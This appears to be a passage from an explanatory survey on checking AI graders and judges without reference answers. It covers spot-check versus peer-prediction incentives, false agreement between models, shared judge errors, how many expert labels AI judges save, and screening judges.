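In the running example, giving a point for each correct verdict would still favour graders who always say "good". Gao and colleagues instead use Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction, but compare the grader's report with the trusted one instead of a peer's. If the trusted grader is always right, an honest grader matches it 80% of the time on the same answer and 69.2% of the time on different answers, so the honest grader averages 0.108 points. A grader who always says "good" averages zero. If a point is worth $10, an honest grader earns an average of $1.08 per checked answer. If reading an answer takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the designer must therefore check at least 0.10/1.08, or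 9.3%, of the answers. If a quick glance gives the right impression 60% of the time, lazy graders average 0.036 points when checked. Reading then gains a grader only 0.072 points more than glancing, and the required share rises to 14%.

Doubling the value of a point halves the number of checks needed. The average bonus for honest work stays the same, but pay depends more on luck, because even an honest grader loses a point on about 14% of the checked answers.

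Using peer prediction to pay for unchecked answers can require many more checks than flat pay does. Suppose again that half of the answers are long and that two graders grade by length, both calling every long answer "good". Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they average 0.5 points per unchecked answer, while honest graders average 0.065. If a point is worth $10 on both checked and unchecked answers, honest work would pay more than grading by length only if the designer checked at least 82% of the answers. Smaller peer payments would lower that share, but never below the 9.3% that flat pay requires.

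Gao and colleagues compare flat pay with the peer prediction schemes they knew of that work for small groups and don't require advance knowledge of the graders' signals. They prove that flat pay needs no more outside checks than any of these schemes. With flat pay, the checks only have to make honest work worthwhile for each grader separately, but with peer prediction they must also outweigh what the group can gain if everyone takes the same shortcut.

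This test is demanding for peer prediction because honest grading must earn at least as much reward as every other equilibrium. If graders have no shared shortcut, or never settle on one, honest grading can be stable without any checks. But the result strongly supports spot checks wherever a trusted source exists, as in most classrooms.

Checking a few students can also give the rest a reason to be honest. Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 proposal by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in a tree. Staff check the students at the top, and peer prediction scores everyone below them. When the students in one layer are honest, those in the layer below have an incentive to be honest too. Every student must know which layer they are in.

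*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how effective a peer prediction scheme is by the amount of spot-checking that would work equally well.

### What contradictions reveal

Without any outside checks, graders' contradictions can still prove that some of their reports are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use this to study false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of all false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate of false agreement is

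*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them when their errors are independent, and 2.5% when their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The share that both accept can't exceed 5%, because the second model rejects the other 95%.

Calculating this rate requires labels (reference answers for the individual claims). Gorbett and colleagues find a lower limit without labels by pairing each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both, they are wrong about the same claim. The proportion of pairs on which this happens is the lower limit, called the consistency floor.

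In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs, each containing a true claim and a false claim that contradicts it. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction shows that they share an error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, which looks the same as agreement on the truth when there is no reference answer. The rate of false agreement is therefore 10%, but the contradictions only establish a floor of 6%.

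Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted on three of the datasets were false. The certified lower bound on that share was 2% to 11%. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements, less than 3% were false.

The floor on shared errors is least useful for models that answer consistently, which are the graders people would most like to use. These models rarely accept both a claim and its opposite, so the floor can be close to zero even when they share many errors. Without labels, there is also no useful upper limit, because every claim that both models accept could be false.

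Choosing models from different families barely reduced false agreement. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, the average error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But false agreement was 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them, and another way of reading the activations gave a slight difference in the opposite direction. The formula helps explain this, because about half of false agreement came from *p*₁*p*₂, which depends on accuracy and not on the correlation. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so measuring a particular pair is much more informative than knowing which families its models belong to.

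### Why the judges' scores are not enough

Judges that give numerical scores have the same problem. Suppose every judge on a panel gives well-formatted answers two points more than plain ones. The well-formatted answers may be two points better, or the judges may all overrate formatting by two points. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this. If we add any amount to an answer's true quality and subtract it from every judge's error, the scores and the disagreement between judges stay the same. Detecting an error common to all the judges therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

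Disagreement among judges can be a misleading sign of error in their average score. Suppose four judges make independent errors, each with a variance of 4. They disagree a lot, but the error in their average has a variance of only 1. If all four instead make the same error, also with a variance of 4, they never disagree, and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

Shared errors do more damage when the panel picks the best of many answers, because the winner is often one the judges overrate. If the panel's errors are roughly normally distributed, the winner's score among 32 answers can overstate its quality by up to 2.6 standard deviations of those errors on average.

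Afrin and Shihab call the outside evidence an anchor. When we compare the judges with an imperfect anchor, its mistakes look like an error that all the judges share. Using two anchors solves this if their mistakes are unrelated, because only the judges' errors then appear in both comparisons. The anchors should preferably be of different kinds, such as an exact answer checker and a separate AI judge.

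Good anchors are hard to find for open-ended questions. Afrin and Shihab used two AI judges from different families as anchors, and the judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Their method for guaranteeing a limit on the panel's error gave no useful limit from 80 pairs of answers, even with an exact answer checker. They estimate that it would need about 100,000 pairs.

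### How many labels an AI judge can save

Estimating how often a system is right takes far fewer labels, and an AI judge can reduce the number further. Suppose a judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. Experts then check 200 of those answers and pass 80%, while the judge passes 87% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is seven points too high on this sample, so subtracting seven points from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 78% for the system.

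Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how far such corrections can reduce the need for expert labels. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, each expert label is worth at most 1/(1 − *ρ*²) expert labels used alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. They prove that *ρ*² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

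The graders in the running example save much less expert labeling. They are right 80% of the time about a system that is right 90% of the time, so *ρ*² is 0.17 and 100 expert labels would be worth about 120. If the graders were right 95% of the time, 100 labels would be worth about 250. High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee any saving, because a judge that passed every answer would agree with them 90% of the time without reducing the number of labels needed.

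Dorner and colleagues calculated how many labels a judge could save at most on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot test. With pass-or-fail verdicts, each label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. The limit can be higher when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the more general limit is four. The limit also applies to crowd workers, whose majority verdict saves few labels if it is less accurate than the system they grade.

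*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses similar mathematics to plan studies. Suppose a study would need 200 human reviews without AI ratings, and *ρ*² is 0.7. Adding 2,000 AI ratings reduces the number of human reviews needed for the same precision to 65, while adding 400 reduces it to 100. At least 60 human reviews are needed however many AI ratings are added. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a *ρ*² of 0.7 would require a judge more accurate than the model it grades, so these savings may not be available when grading the newest models.

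Concentrating human reviews where the judge is weakest also reduces the number needed. In another of Kim's examples, a judge predicts human ratings well for half of 1,000 items (*ρ*² = 0.8) and poorly for the rest (*ρ*² = 0.3). The most efficient plan uses 33 reviews in the first half and 61 in the second, for a total of 94. Spreading the reviews evenly would take about 101. *Metric Match* (2026) uses AI-generated labels to select a representative set of items for experts to label. This cut the number of expert labels needed to measure a judge's reliability by an average of 32.5% compared with random selection.

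### Choosing what to check

An accurate average doesn't show which individual verdicts are wrong. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this without labels by giving each verdict of a panel a risk score. The score is higher when:

- the panel has no clear preference
- individual judges' confidence doesn't fit what the other judges' verdicts would predict
- the verdict depends on conditions such as the order of the answers or the strictness of the instructions.

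They compared the score with four simpler measures of uncertainty on five benchmarks.

| Wrong majority verdicts | All items | Half with the lowest risk scores | Lowest-risk half by the best simpler measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34.3% | 19.5% | 22.2% |
| HaluEval | 19.4% | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| MMLU | 23.0% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| LLMBar | 37.1% | 23.8% | 26.5% |
| LLMEval² | 21.0% | 16.0% | 17.0% |

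The risk score helps decide which verdicts people should check first, although simpler measures provide most of the same benefit. It can't show that the remaining verdicts are correct, because a verdict will look safe if every judge confidently makes the same mistake even when the order of the answers and the instructions change.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, use checks without labels to choose the judges themselves. Their case study had two small AI models write feedback for dental hygiene students. Five AI judges scored the feedback on seven measures, including correctness and safety. Three of the judges ran on local computers, and the other two were the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. After defining the measures, the researchers proposed five steps:

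1. Look for missing, invalid or constant scores.
2. Keep a local judge if, on most measures, its rankings agree with the commercial judges' about as well as theirs agree with each other.
3. Test whether judges favour models from their own family or the family that supplied the training data.
4. Check whether the choice between the two feedback models depends on the judge.
5. Have experts grade the feedback independently and compare their grades with the judges'.

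Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, met the second step's standard on six of the seven measures, while Granite-4.2-30B met it on only one. The screening also drew attention to 35 responses that had hit the length limit, most of which ended in repeated or irrelevant text. GPT-6.1 Sol rated these 35 responses slightly more complete than the rest.

The second step tests whether a judge resembles the commercial models, so it could reject a judge that is more accurate than they are. A judge also passes more easily when the measure is noisy, because a real difference is then harder to detect. The judges differed greatly in strictness. For the same model's feedback, GPT-6.1 Sol gave an average correctness score of 0.73 and Granite-4.2-30B gave 0.95, while no judge's average scores for the two feedback models differed by more than 0.036.

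Only experts could determine which judge was more accurate, and the researchers had not yet carried out the fifth step. Claude had written the reference feedback, and no expert had checked that either. DeShong and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to save experts' time, not to replace them.

### Substitutes for a reference answer

When nobody can supply a complete reference answer, people may still be able to check part of an answer. A computer can run code against tests or substitute a proposed solution into an equation, and a person can look up cited sources. In the UQ project, which collected AI answers to unsolved Stack Exchange questions, one common failure was citing references that don't exist. The AI screening missed these, although a literature search could have exposed them. But an answer can pass all such checks and still be wrong elsewhere.

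Later events can settle other questions. For UQ, Nie and colleagues monitor whether the person who asked a question on Stack Exchange eventually accepts an answer. The acceptance comes too late for anyone who needed the answer earlier, but a designer who has kept the graders' reports can use it to find out which graders were right.

In mathematics, a formal proof can take the place of a reference answer. A proof assistant (a program such as Lean) checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on how many graders find the argument convincing. Formal proofs could settle how many problems GPT-6-Astra solved in OpenProblemBench, where the four AI graders disagreed. People would still have to confirm that each formal statement means the same as the original problem. Many other questions have no formal version, such as the UQ questions that ask for the title of a science-fiction book someone only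 partly remembers.

For questions without reference answers, Nie and colleagues rely on expert review after AI screening. They tested the screening on 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has reference answers. The best method required two models to approve an answer unanimously after repeated checks of its relevance, logic and correctness. It passed 40 answers, of which 16 were right, and rejected another 49 right answers.

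The screening raised the share of right answers from 13% to 40%, which would save reviewers a lot of time. Its accuracy was 85%, but rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate, so accuracy is a poor measure of screening when right answers are rare. On the unsolved questions, where right answers were probably even rarer, most of the answers people checked were wrong.

The screening was also a poor basis for ranking models. Nie and colleagues ranked five models using six screening methods of varying strength, and four of the five came first under at least one. Their public website therefore ranks models by how many questions people have confirmed each model solved. But more than a third of the answers that passed the screening were still unchecked when the paper appeared, and the researchers say they lacked the expertise to verify them all.
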